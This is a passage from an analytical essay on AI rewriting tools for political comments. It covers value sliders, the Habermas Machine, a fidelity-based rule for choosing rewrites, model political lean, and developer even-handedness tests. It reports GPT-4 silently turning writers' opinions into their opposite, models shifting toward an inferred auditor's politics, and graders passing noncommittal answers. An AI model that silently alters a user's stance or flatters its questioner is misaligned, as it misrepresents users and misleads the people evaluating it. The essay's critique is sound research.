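A slider for values may be least reliable in the middle, where people with mixed views would want to set it. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 almost never lost a strong stance but usually lost a moderate one, and the same may be true of values.

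Sliders could also make a draft less faithful to the writer's views. If a writer who mentioned culture once turns Tradition all the way up, the model may add religious reasons the writer never gave. A safer slider would change only the emphasis among reasons already in the draft.

In research that Shahid and colleagues review, arguments persuade better when they appeal to the audience's values, so some writers would want to select their readers' values instead of their own. An opponent of same-sex marriage writing for liberal readers, for example, might choose Universalism. People have always adapted their arguments to their audience, but a slider lets them do it without really engaging with the value, and readers would get a false idea of the writer's reasons.

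### Personal and role-played models

A personal model would use someone's earlier writing or stated preferences to keep their voice and values. A role-playing model would take on a described character, such as a devout Hindu who supports equal legal rights. Shahid and colleagues propose experimenting with both, citing studies in which models that played roles balanced prosocial and individualistic values much as people do. Those studies used role-play and moral scenarios, and don't show that playing a role helps a model keep the argument in a person's draft.

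A profile is also weaker evidence than the draft itself. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, even when given 200 of a person's survey answers, predicted the rest poorly. And people change their minds. Suppose a writer's support for same-sex marriage, on a scale from 0 to 100, was once 20 and is now 50. If a tool gives the old profile a weight of 30%, the new text will express support of 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20, or 41. If the tool then adds that text to the profile, it counts its own influence as evidence of what the writer thinks.

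Shahid and colleagues recommend letting users configure a model within safety and legal limits. Drawing on a 2024 paper by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues about the benefits and risks of personalization, they also warn that personalization could reinforce people's existing beliefs, deepen echo chambers and increase polarization.

The danger depends on what the tool does with the profile. A rewrite that keeps the opinion in a draft adds little to an echo chamber, because the writer was about to post that opinion anyway. Autocomplete is riskier when it offers writers arguments for their usual side on an issue they haven't yet considered. The later experiment by Huq and colleagues partly supports this concern. When a model was given only the user's stance and argued for it firmly, discussion groups moved further apart. But the model had no personal profile, so the experiment didn't test personalization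 directly. A cautious design could learn a writer's spelling, vocabulary and preferred length, and take opinions only from the current draft.

### The Habermas Machine

A system for group discussions provides a precedent for several of these features. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes statements that members of a group can endorse despite their disagreements. It uses two versions of Chinchilla, an older language model, which the researchers trained for the task:

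1. About five people each write their opinion on a question in private.
2. One model writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. The other model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the statements.
4. The software runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and selects the most successful statements.
5. The participants rank these statements and write critiques of the winner. The system then writes and selects revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

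A small example shows how the election favors compromise. Suppose a group has statements for and against lowering the voting age, plus a compromise. Two people rank them "for, compromise, against", and two rank them in the opposite order. The fifth ranks them "compromise, for, against". The compromise beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranked it first.

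The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. In one, group members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, revisions based on the critiques did better than revisions that ignored them, so participants weren't just preferring whatever came last.

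People's own positions also converged. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points after discussions with the machine but didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Positions converged even in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation itself may matter more than having an AI do it.

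The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

*The Deliberative Deficit*, a 2026 critique, argues that high rankings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model merely found wording everyone could accept. Participants' reports lend this some support. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%, so people often endorsed a statement without changing their minds. Tessler and colleagues reply that a person may reasonably endorse a statement as a fair record of a continuing disagreement.

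Others object to making agreement the goal. According to Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as evidence of success. This is partly unfair, because the researchers trained the machine to win endorsements, not to change people's positions, but they did choose common ground as the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, a critic who argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the machine gives people a secondary role.

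In a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method. A writing tool that displayed a "faithful to your draft" badge could create the same misplaced trust.

A comment published under one person's name should express that person's view, so the Habermas Machine's goal of writing a group statement that gives weight to five people's views is the wrong one for it. Even in the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said in a third of rounds that their original opinion expressed their current view better than the final group statement did. A writing tool could still use the same method of generating many versions, predicting which ones the writer would accept as their own, and revising after criticism.

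### A rule for choosing a rewrite

Let *d* be the draft and *R* a set of possible versions that includes the draft. For each version *r*, the software estimates how constructive it is, *C*(*r*), how far its stance is from the draft's, *S*(*d*, *r*), and how far its values are from the draft's, *V*(*d*, *r*). The rule is then:

choose the *r* in *R* with the highest *C*(*r*), provided that *S*(*d*, *r*) < *a* and *V*(*d*, *r*) < *b*

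The limits *a* and *b* are the largest changes the designers are willing to risk. The original draft always passes because its distance from itself is zero, so the tool keeps it if no rewrite passes.

A simpler approach would reduce a text's constructiveness score by a penalty for changing the writer's stance, but then a high enough score could outweigh a reversed opinion. Suppose a faithful rewrite scores 60 for constructiveness and a reversed one scores 90, with a stance distance of 80. With a penalty of 0.3 per point of distance, the reversed text scores 90 − 24 = 66 and beats the faithful one. The rule would exclude the reversed text whatever its score, because its stance distance exceeds the limit. Reranking in the British study avoided this trade-off because it chose the version predicted to distort the writer's stance least and didn't score constructiveness.

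### One draft, from start to finish

A comment from the 2026 study by Shahid and colleagues shows how the features could work together. An Indian writer opposed legalizing gay marriage, arguing that nature made people male and female, that marriage is meant for having children, and that legalization would affect India's heritage and culture. GPT-4 turned the comment into an argument against the writer's position.

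The tool asks the writer to rate their support for legalization from 0 to 100, and the writer chooses 5. It then lists the four reasons it found (nature, children, heritage and culture), and the writer confirms them. If the software labels nature as Conformity and the other three as Tradition, the draft's values are 75% Tradition and 25% Conformity.

The model writes several versions, and the software scores them. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.2, the results might look like this. The scores are invented, but the last row describes GPT-4's actual rewrite.

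| Version | Constructiveness | Stance distance | Value distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft | 40 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Keeps all four reasons, with culture first | 60 | 3 | 0 | Passes and wins |
| Leaves out nature | 65 | 4 | 0.25 | Fails on values |
| Opposes legalization because it would cause unrest | 65 | 2 | 1 | Fails on values |
| Keeps the reasons but says only that India shouldn't rush | 75 | 30 | 0 | Fails on stance |
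| GPT-4's rewrite in favor of legalization | 80 | 85 | 0.75 | Fails on both |

Each value distance is the same half-sum used to compare value mixes before and after rewriting, expressed as a fraction. For example, leaving out nature raises Tradition from 75% to 100% and lowers Conformity from 25% to zero, so the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

The winning version might read: "India should not legalize gay marriage. It would affect our culture and our heritage. I also believe that marriage is meant for having children, and that nature made us male and female for this reason." The tool shows this version beside the writer's draft and marks "for this reason" as an addition, because the writer never said why nature made two sexes. The writer can remove those words, ask for a version in a different tone, or post the original draft.

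### How to measure the distances, and where this fails

Human readers are the best judges of stance distance. Several people who don't know which text is the draft can rate the stance of each text on a scale from 0 to 100, and the software can compare the texts' average ratings. Collecting these ratings takes too long for someone waiting to post a comment, so a live tool would need a model that predicts them and is regularly checked against real ones.

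Such predictions can be far off for a single text. Tessler and colleagues estimated people's positions by measuring where the embeddings of their written opinions fell between "agree" and "disagree". The estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with people's own ratings, and so accounted for about 41% of the variation. That is useful for studying hundreds of groups. But if people's ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the typical error for one person would be 30 × √(1 − 0.41), or about 23 points, which is too large for a limit of 10 to mean much.

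A single scale also loses the qualifications in a writer's position. Suppose a draft scores 15 on legalizing same-sex marriage and 90 on protecting LGBTQ rights, and a rewrite scores 85 and 95. The average change is 37.5 points, but the position on marriage has moved by 70. Using the largest change on any of the writer's claims, instead of the average, would keep a small change on one claim from obscuring a reversal on another.

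Value distance is a coarse measure for short comments, which may have only four or five value labels. Changing one label moves the distance by 0.2 or more, so small differences in the limit have no effect. The distance can also understate a reversal if the labels don't distinguish support for a value from rejection of it. For example, GPT-4's rewrite mentions culture and heritage only to deny that legalization would necessarily affect them. Counting this as Tradition gives a distance of 0.75, while counting it as a rejection of the writer's concern gives 1.

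Two different reasons can also have the same value label. If a rewrite replaces an appeal to India's heritage with an appeal to a religious commandment, both count as Tradition and the distance between them is zero, but the writer now appears to be arguing from scripture. The tool would need to compare the claims as well as the values. Gao and colleagues' measure can't detect this change, because it compares a person's survey answers with the assistant's, not a draft with a rewrite.

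Constructiveness is the least settled of the three measures, since GPT-4 and human readers give different reasons for their choices. Choosing the rewrite with the highest constructiveness score also makes errors in the other measures more harmful. Suppose the stance check misses one in ten softened rewrites, and softened rewrites score higher for constructiveness than faithful ones. If the model produces three softened versions, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one passes the check, and the rule will then choose a softened version. With ten softened versions, the chance is 65%. Generating more candidates can therefore make the tool less faithful unless the check is very accurate.

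Even with accurate measures, the tool could serve some groups better than others. Suppose 90% of the rewrites of supporters' drafts pass both limits, but only 40% of those of opponents' drafts. If the tool makes three independent attempts per draft, it would have no rewrite to offer 0.1% of supporters and 22% of opponents. It wouldn't misrepresent any of these people, but opponents would get much less help. Designers would need to record how often the tool returns only the draft, separately for each group, and improve the rewrites instead of loosening the limits.

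## When should a tool decline to carry a writer's view as it stands?

A tool that checks only for fidelity will preserve any opinion in a draft. If a draft claims that Muslims are violent by nature, the rule for choosing a rewrite will select the most constructive version that still makes that claim. Measuring stance more accurately wouldn't help decide whether the tool should write that version at all.

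### Fidelity to the writer

People who ask for better wording have not asked anyone to reconsider their beliefs. The distinction matters most for those who depend on the tool, such as people writing in a second language, because they may find it hardest to spot and repair a sentence whose meaning has changed.

When software softens every objection to same-sex marriage in a thread, it also misleads readers by making the dispute look nearly over. Supporters might then stop arguing for a change that most of their neighbors still oppose.

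Users may also turn away from a tool that softens their convictions. Shahid and colleagues warn that conservative users will get worse service, and cite research linking political alienation to more extreme positions and to far-right platforms such as Truth Social. Their own experiments didn't test this. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. A perceived slant seems to put some people off using a chatbot, but that is very different from radicalizing them.

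### Protection of the people written about

A gay man reading a thread has no say in what the tool writes about him. If it produces a demeaning comment, the company behind it has helped write that comment, which is different from hosting someone else's.

Good prose can also make contempt more effective. A crude insult puts readers on guard against its author and gives moderators something to find. AI assistance tends to make writers seem better educated and more trustworthy, so a fluent version that is just as contemptuous may not raise the same suspicion. It may also get past moderation software. Carstens and Friess (2024) point out in *AI Within Online Discussions* that tools for detecting incivility rely mostly on simple markers such as name-calling and vulgarity.

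They also cite research by Soral and colleagues, in which frequent exposure to incivility on social media made it seem normal and strengthened negative stereotypes of minorities. This is better evidence for removing insults than for refusing to help with politely worded hostility, which may not have the same effect.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A right to publish an opinion doesn't include a right to a company's help in phrasing it, so a refusal can respect the writer's autonomy as long as the writer can still post the draft. And people can respect a group's dignity without accepting its political demands. One Indian opponent of same-sex marriage in the 2026 study thought gay couples should be free to live together as committed partners, but wanted marriage kept for a man and a woman. Many gay people would find this view hurtful, but it is about an institution and doesn't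 imply that they are less than human.

### Why most models favor protection

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that most of them strongly and consistently put care and fairness first. The researchers name four overlapping causes: liberal-leaning training text, training on human feedback, the dominance of liberal ideas in academic ethics, and safety training. They also compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the later versions generally leaned further left, which is firmer evidence than the models' own accounts of their training.

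The values in moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral intuitions, include care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American conservatives tend to stress the last three more than liberals do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models give care and fairness more weight, relative to those three, than people do. The larger and more capable models from each company were further from the human baseline.

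It is less clear when the lean appears. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), OLMo 3 models leaned the same way at every stage of training, and only the strength of the lean varied. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, mostly gave left-leaning policy advice, though more mildly than chatbots. However, base models are hard to test because they don't reliably follow instructions. The most likely explanation is that some of the lean comes from the training text and later training strengthens it.

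Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after its later training. The base model sided sometimes with the right and sometimes with the left, writing that Medicare for All would be "a disaster" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The trained model instead listed arguments from several perspectives. That suits a chatbot answering a political question, but in a rewriting tool it would turn a firm opinion into a noncommittal one. The same tendency might explain why GPT-4 softened comments by opponents of same-sex marriage, but not why it left supporters' comments as firm as before.

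### Is a left-leaning model inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean is a predictable result of training models well. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest.
2. Being harmless means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and these aims overlap with progressive ethics.
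3. Being honest means following the best evidence, while denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right.
4. Developers' guidelines don't tell models to honor loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives value more.
5. A model that follows the guidelines will therefore lean left, and researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against the guidelines.

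Hagendorff also cites research that links left-leaning people with open-mindedness, and left-led governments with lower inequality and better public health. These findings are averages, and they can't show who is right about marriage.

Conservatives share many of these aims, which weakens the point about harmlessness. When participants in the 2026 study answered hostile claims about Islam, Universalism made up 42% of the values in Christians' comments and 32% in atheists'. The groups were small, but tolerance of another religion isn't confined to the secular left. Whom these aims protect also depends on the country. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found that four models all supported the rights of religious minorities in Pakistan, where those minorities include Christians. A conservative Christian in Texas may see such a principle as progressive,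 even though it may protect conservative Christians in Lahore.

The point about honesty applies to vaccines, but no fact settles whether marriage should include same-sex couples. Hagendorff doesn't discuss that a writing tool is also dishonest when it gives someone an opinion they reject, because the rewrite is then a false statement about that person.

Hagendorff says that current discussions of alignment don't consider the missing conservative values. That is a choice, and developers could make a different one. Hagendorff would presumably reply that a model that deferred to authority or tradition would be less harmless. But a tool can keep a writer's appeal to tradition without itself giving priority to tradition.

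Helpfulness is one of the three aims given at the start, but it plays no part in the conclusion. It is the main aim of a rewriting tool, where it mostly means doing what the writer asked.

### What the measurements show

If the lean were inevitable, every model with this training should have it. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested 11 models on 89 political statements, using 30 combinations of wording and instructions. For the left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed, then calculated

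bias = (*B*(right) − *B*(left)) / 2

where −1 is entirely left-wing and +1 entirely right-wing. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so *B*(left) is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, *B*(right) is −0.2 and its bias is −0.35.

Base models scored around zero, though with a lot of uncertainty, and models trained to follow instructions were generally further left. But GPT-4, which had also had this training, was close to the center, which is evidence that the training doesn't inevitably move a model left. Still, a questionnaire score may not predict how a model will rewrite text, because in another study GPT-4 turned opponents' comments on same-sex marriage into neutral or supportive ones (the two studies may have used different versions).

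These models are old, but newer ones also give different results on different tasks. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire, and their answers generally agreed most with the left-wing parties. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the government's summary of each, and mostly sided with centrist parties. However, some of the results may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes, and a model that had memorized the results would look centrist if centrist parties usually backed the winning side.

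The answer format also matters in tests of political bias. According to Capital Gains, a recent Washington Post test found that models from OpenAI and DeepSeek gave more progressive answers than neutral and conservative answers combined, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was mostly neutral. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the test limited answers to 30 words. Tam makes a similar point about tests that force a model to agree or disagree, which rule out a balanced answer.

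A model's political lean also depends on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but shifted strongly to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. Developers can also train a model to lean either way. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes models trained by the same method on either Democrats' or Republicans' survey answers. Given a post about a dispute at work, the Democratic version blamed the employer and the Republican one upheld workplace policy. Hagendorff could say that the Republican version was no longer properly aligned, but that would make the left lean inevitable only by definition.

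For a writing tool, the most relevant test is whether a model will argue for a position at all. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested couldn't or wouldn't argue for authoritarian views, or for views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Most would argue for left-liberal positions more extreme than their own. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models mostly succeeded at writing neutral summaries of political news. But summarizing a centrist news report is easier than conveying an angry person's opinion, so the first result is more worrying. The left-liberal lean is common and developers should expect it, but neither study shows that a tool must pass it on to the writer.

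### How close to neutral can a tool get?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, because the political center is itself a position, staying silent favors whichever side is already stronger, and developers can't remove every bias from the training data or from the people who rate answers. But the paper follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and it proposes eight ways to approximate it. The table adapts six of them to a writing tool.

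| Technique | What a writing tool would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to rewrite the draft | No help, and bias if it mostly refuses one side |
| Avoidance | Correct the spelling and leave the argument alone | The writer may not know why the help is so limited |
| Reasonable pluralism | Add the other main views | The comment stops being the writer's own |
| Output transparency | Label any change of meaning | Harmful text may remain |
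| Uniform neutrality | Treat drafts alike, whoever wrote them | The same rule may still affect one side more |
| Reflective neutrality | Use a model that shares the writer's leaning | No protection for the people written about |

The other two are disclosing a model's overall bias and having a range of models with different leanings.

A writing tool is probably most useful when it is uniformly neutral, labels its changes, and refuses in a few cases. Designers can test for uniform neutrality by swapping the groups in a draft. If the tool declines to polish "Muslims are all violent" but improves "evangelicals are all violent", it isn't applying the same rule to both.

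Even a tool that passes this test won't affect everyone equally. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible. Suppose 6% of opponents' drafts on a thread contain dehumanizing language, compared with 2% of supporters'. A tool that perfectly applies a rule against such language will refuse opponents three times as often. That gap alone doesn't show bias, but designers should check that the tool isn't also refusing harmless drafts from opponents.

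A tool also needs a standard for what to refuse. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for models in the German public sector, compares their output with the values of the German constitution, which belong to no single party. Critics can then argue from a public text, although designers of a tool for both India and the United States would have two constitutions to consider.

### Civil by whose standards?

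Carstens and Friess object that the standards are unequal. Tools for improving discussion typically reward formal arguments, which people with more education have had more practice making. They also typically penalize vulgar language, which can mean penalizing ordinary speech. Raters have been more likely to label African American English as toxic, but "I saw his ass", for example, can mean "I saw him" and needn't be an insult.

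People also argue by telling stories, joking and showing anger, and groups with little power have often needed disruption to get attention. If a tool treats all this as bad style, people may start to censor themselves. Carstens and Friess argue that builders who can foresee such effects and ignore them show "objectionable indifference" to the people affected.

A rewriting tool might reduce this inequality, because AI assistance makes writers seem more educated and so gives people without much formal education the style that readers reward. But it does this by making them sound like someone else, and it puts pressure on people who would rather sound like themselves to do the same.

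Another reply is that a tool can protect people from attacks without enforcing politeness. Carstens and Friess themselves cite Zizi Papacharissi, who argued in 2004 that rudeness alone isn't uncivil and that the concern is behavior that threatens democracy, such as attacks on social groups. By this standard, a gay woman can swear about a law, but a paragraph describing Muslims as a disease is a problem even if it is courteous. Designers can also aim for more than politeness. Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025), for example, recommend building AI that supports equality and reciprocity as well as civility and rational argument.

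These replies answer much of the critique, provided designers act on them. The critique still applies to a button that is presented as making a comment "constructive" but mostly removes anger.

### Three drafts

The first two of these drafts come from the 2026 study, and the third is invented. The tool could rewrite each one faithfully, change it and say so, or openly refuse.

**A religious objection to same-sex marriage.** An Indian participant wrote that marriage is sacred and unites two souls, and that God created men and women to share everything. A faithful rewrite might read: "I believe marriage is sacred. God created men and women to share their lives, so marriage should be only between a man and a woman." Refusing to help would exclude a view that many religious people hold, and changing the reasons would misrepresent the writer's faith.

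The participant also wrote that homosexuality "is being normalised but it is not good for the society to function", which is harder to handle because it is a judgement about gay people's place in society, not only about marriage. It is still a moral opinion, and the tool should keep it without adding arguments for it. The tool could point out that readers may take the sentence as an attack on gay people, and ask whether the writer wants to include it.

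An American participant wrote that Islam has a long history of violence and that Islamic terrorism "is condoned by Muslims". The second claim is false of Muslims in general. A faithful rewrite would make that falsehood more convincing, but a complete refusal would also reject the criticism of Islam's history, which the writer is entitled to make.

GPT-4's rewrite added a claim that the vast majority of Muslims seek peace and a call for unity across communities, though the participant had said nothing of the kind. A better version would say that *some* Muslims condone terrorism, and keep the writer's view that the religion is prone to violence. The tool would mark the change and explain that many Muslims condemn terrorism. Since the tool can get facts wrong, the writer should be able to dispute the correction. If the writer simply insists on the original claim, the tool can decline to improve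 that sentence.

A tool should decline to rewrite a dehumanizing insult. Suppose a writer calls gay people vermin and says they shouldn't be allowed to marry. A faithful rewrite would polish the comparison to pests, and no instruction from the writer can justify that to the people it describes. The tool should say that it is refusing because of the comparison, and offer to help explain the objection to same-sex marriage. If the writer accepts, the tool will have changed the comment with the writer's knowledge. If the draft contains only the insult, there is no argument to help with. The same rule applies to a supporter of same-sex marriage who calls religious people vermin.

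| Draft | Faithful rewrite | Declared change | Open refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious objection | Best choice | Only if the writer wants it | Excludes a common moral view |
| False generalization | Spreads a falsehood more effectively | Best choice | Suitable for the false claim alone |
| Dehumanizing insult | Makes contempt more respectable | Possible if there is a separate argument | Best choice |

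Some people will still reject the first row, and those who think a tool should obey its user will reject the last, but both groups can at least see what the tool did.

### Why a silent change fails both sides

A tool that silently changes a writer's stance violates fidelity, because the writer may publish an opinion they don't hold. It also fails by the standards of people who want to protect minorities, because it hides the writer's contempt without removing it. Gay readers then have less reason to be wary of someone who despises them, and a Muslim reader who thanks the writer for a generous comment may get a hostile reply. If writers discover that the tool has been changing the opinions in their drafts, they also have a reason to distrust every later appeal for civility.

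A platform that wants to keep dehumanizing comments off its threads can remove them under published rules, so that the writer knows what happened and can appeal. There is a serious argument for having the tool silently rewrite insults instead. An open refusal lets the writer post the original insult, whereas a silent rewrite might keep it off the thread, and fewer people would be harmed if exposure to insults strengthens stereotypes. But silent rewriting works only while writers don't read what they are about to post, and it treats opponents of same-sex marriage as people whose opinions a company may replace without telling them.

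## Who should set, disclose and check the values in the tool?

When a button on a comment thread turns an objection to same-sex marriage into support for it, at least two companies have shaped the result. One trained the model, and another wrote the instruction sent to the model with the draft. Governments can limit what these companies do, and members of the public have occasionally had a say in the developers' rules.

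### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company also takes public feedback. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records revisions in August 2026 and on October 29, when OpenAI reorganized the guidance around five values. The first value is faithfulness to human intent, which a person asking for a rewrite would want.

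However, a comment box involves more than one person's intent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer (here, the platform that built the button), then those of the user. If the platform's hidden instruction is to write a balanced comment and the user types "keep my opinion", the platform's instruction takes priority wherever the two conflict.

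The model's defaults could also cause trouble. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. That suits a chatbot answering a question about marriage law, but someone who writes a one-sided text and presses "Make this constructive" has not explicitly asked for the result to be one-sided, so the model might balance it. The platform should therefore instruct the model to keep the writer's position and test whether it does, because such instructions have not worked reliably.

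Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a constitution for its models and trains them to treat political views with equal depth and rigor. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support, which is also a good standard for a rewriting tool. The post lists character traits that Anthropic has used in training. One is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", and another is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. A rewriting tool that applied the second trait to a user's comment would remove the opinion the user wanted to express.

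Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules don't fully bind platforms that build on their models. Anthropic lets business customers configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. OpenAI promises to be transparent about the important rules in its own consumer products, and encourages but does not require other companies to do the same.

Critics can still use published rules to ask whether a model's behavior, such as repeatedly replacing appeals to religion, is a fault or a policy. But the company writes the rules, interprets them and decides when a model follows them closely enough to release. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

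### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic's test combines 150 political topics with nine types of task to make 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair contains the same task from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for a policy and one against it. Another model then compares the answers.

In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of about one half or more, and the score is the percentage of pairs that pass. Two further scores record how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges the other side.

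| Model | Published | Setup | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | No system prompt | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | Its own system prompt | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Claude's consumer prompt | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Claude's consumer prompt | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | No system prompt | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | Its own system prompt | 66% |
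| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | No system prompt | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No system prompt | 98.3% |

In between, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Close comparisons between companies are unreliable because the setups differed. The rise from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is more informative, because Anthropic ran both without a system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. About 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed with Mythos 5.1, compared with about 69 with Mythos 5. The improvement came from treating requests for funny political stories and for persuasive arguments more equally. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

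The grading is less certain than these percentages suggest. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of a sample of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But when nearly every pair passes, graders will agree most of the time by luck. Anthropic also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

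For those two graders, κ was 0.55 and observed agreement was 0.92. These figures imply that the graders would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, so they achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement over chance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one source of disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A rewriting tool that replaced an opinion with something pleasant and noncommittal might pass such a grader for the same reason.

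OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A grading model scores answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did.

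OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published description of its test includes rewriting a user's own text. Anthropic's tasks include formal writing, but the model writes the essay from a one-line request. OpenAI's examples are questions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card mentions editing elsewhere, in a test of whether Claude assists covert influence campaigns, and lists "editing copy" among the ordinary tasks that can conceal a harmful request.

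The existing scores can't replace a test of rewriting, because they give credit for some things that would be faults in a rewrite, such as acknowledging opposing views. OpenAI wants a model's coverage to stay neutral however slanted the question is, though its tone may follow the user's. A rewriting tool should do roughly the opposite, changing the tone and keeping the slant. A tool that weakened opinions on both sides equally could still score 100% for even-handedness.

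The tests are also limited by language and country. Anthropic runs its harmful-request tests in seven languages, including Hindi and Arabic, but the topics in its even-handedness tests come from American politics. OpenAI started with American English and says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. This evidence does not show that a model treats Tamil speakers who object to same-sex marriage the same way as those who support it.

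### What the platform controls

The platform chooses the button's label, the hidden instruction, the model, and whether the tool is on by default. These choices matter because writers seldom edit the text they receive, as Röttger and colleagues found. The hidden instruction therefore works much like an editorial policy that neither writers nor readers can see.

Platforms could easily publish that instruction. For example, an outsider who saw the word "balanced" in the prompt that Shahid and colleagues used could guess that the tool might alter firm opinions, and test for it. A useful disclosure would also name the model and its version, record every change with its date, and report how often the tool alters opinions, separately for people on each side. It would mainly serve researchers, journalists and regulators, because telling writers about an assistant's values has not been shown to protect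 their views.

A platform has a fair reason to keep the thresholds of an abuse filter secret, because publishing them could help people evade moderation, but that concern is a weak reason to hide an instruction about tone.

The usual appeal procedures don't fit these tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges most platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post, and to handle complaints about it. But a writer who approved a distorted rewrite has had nothing removed. That person needs a way to post the original draft under the published comment, with a note that the comment misstated their view. The draft would therefore have to be saved, preferably on the writer's own device and not in a company database.

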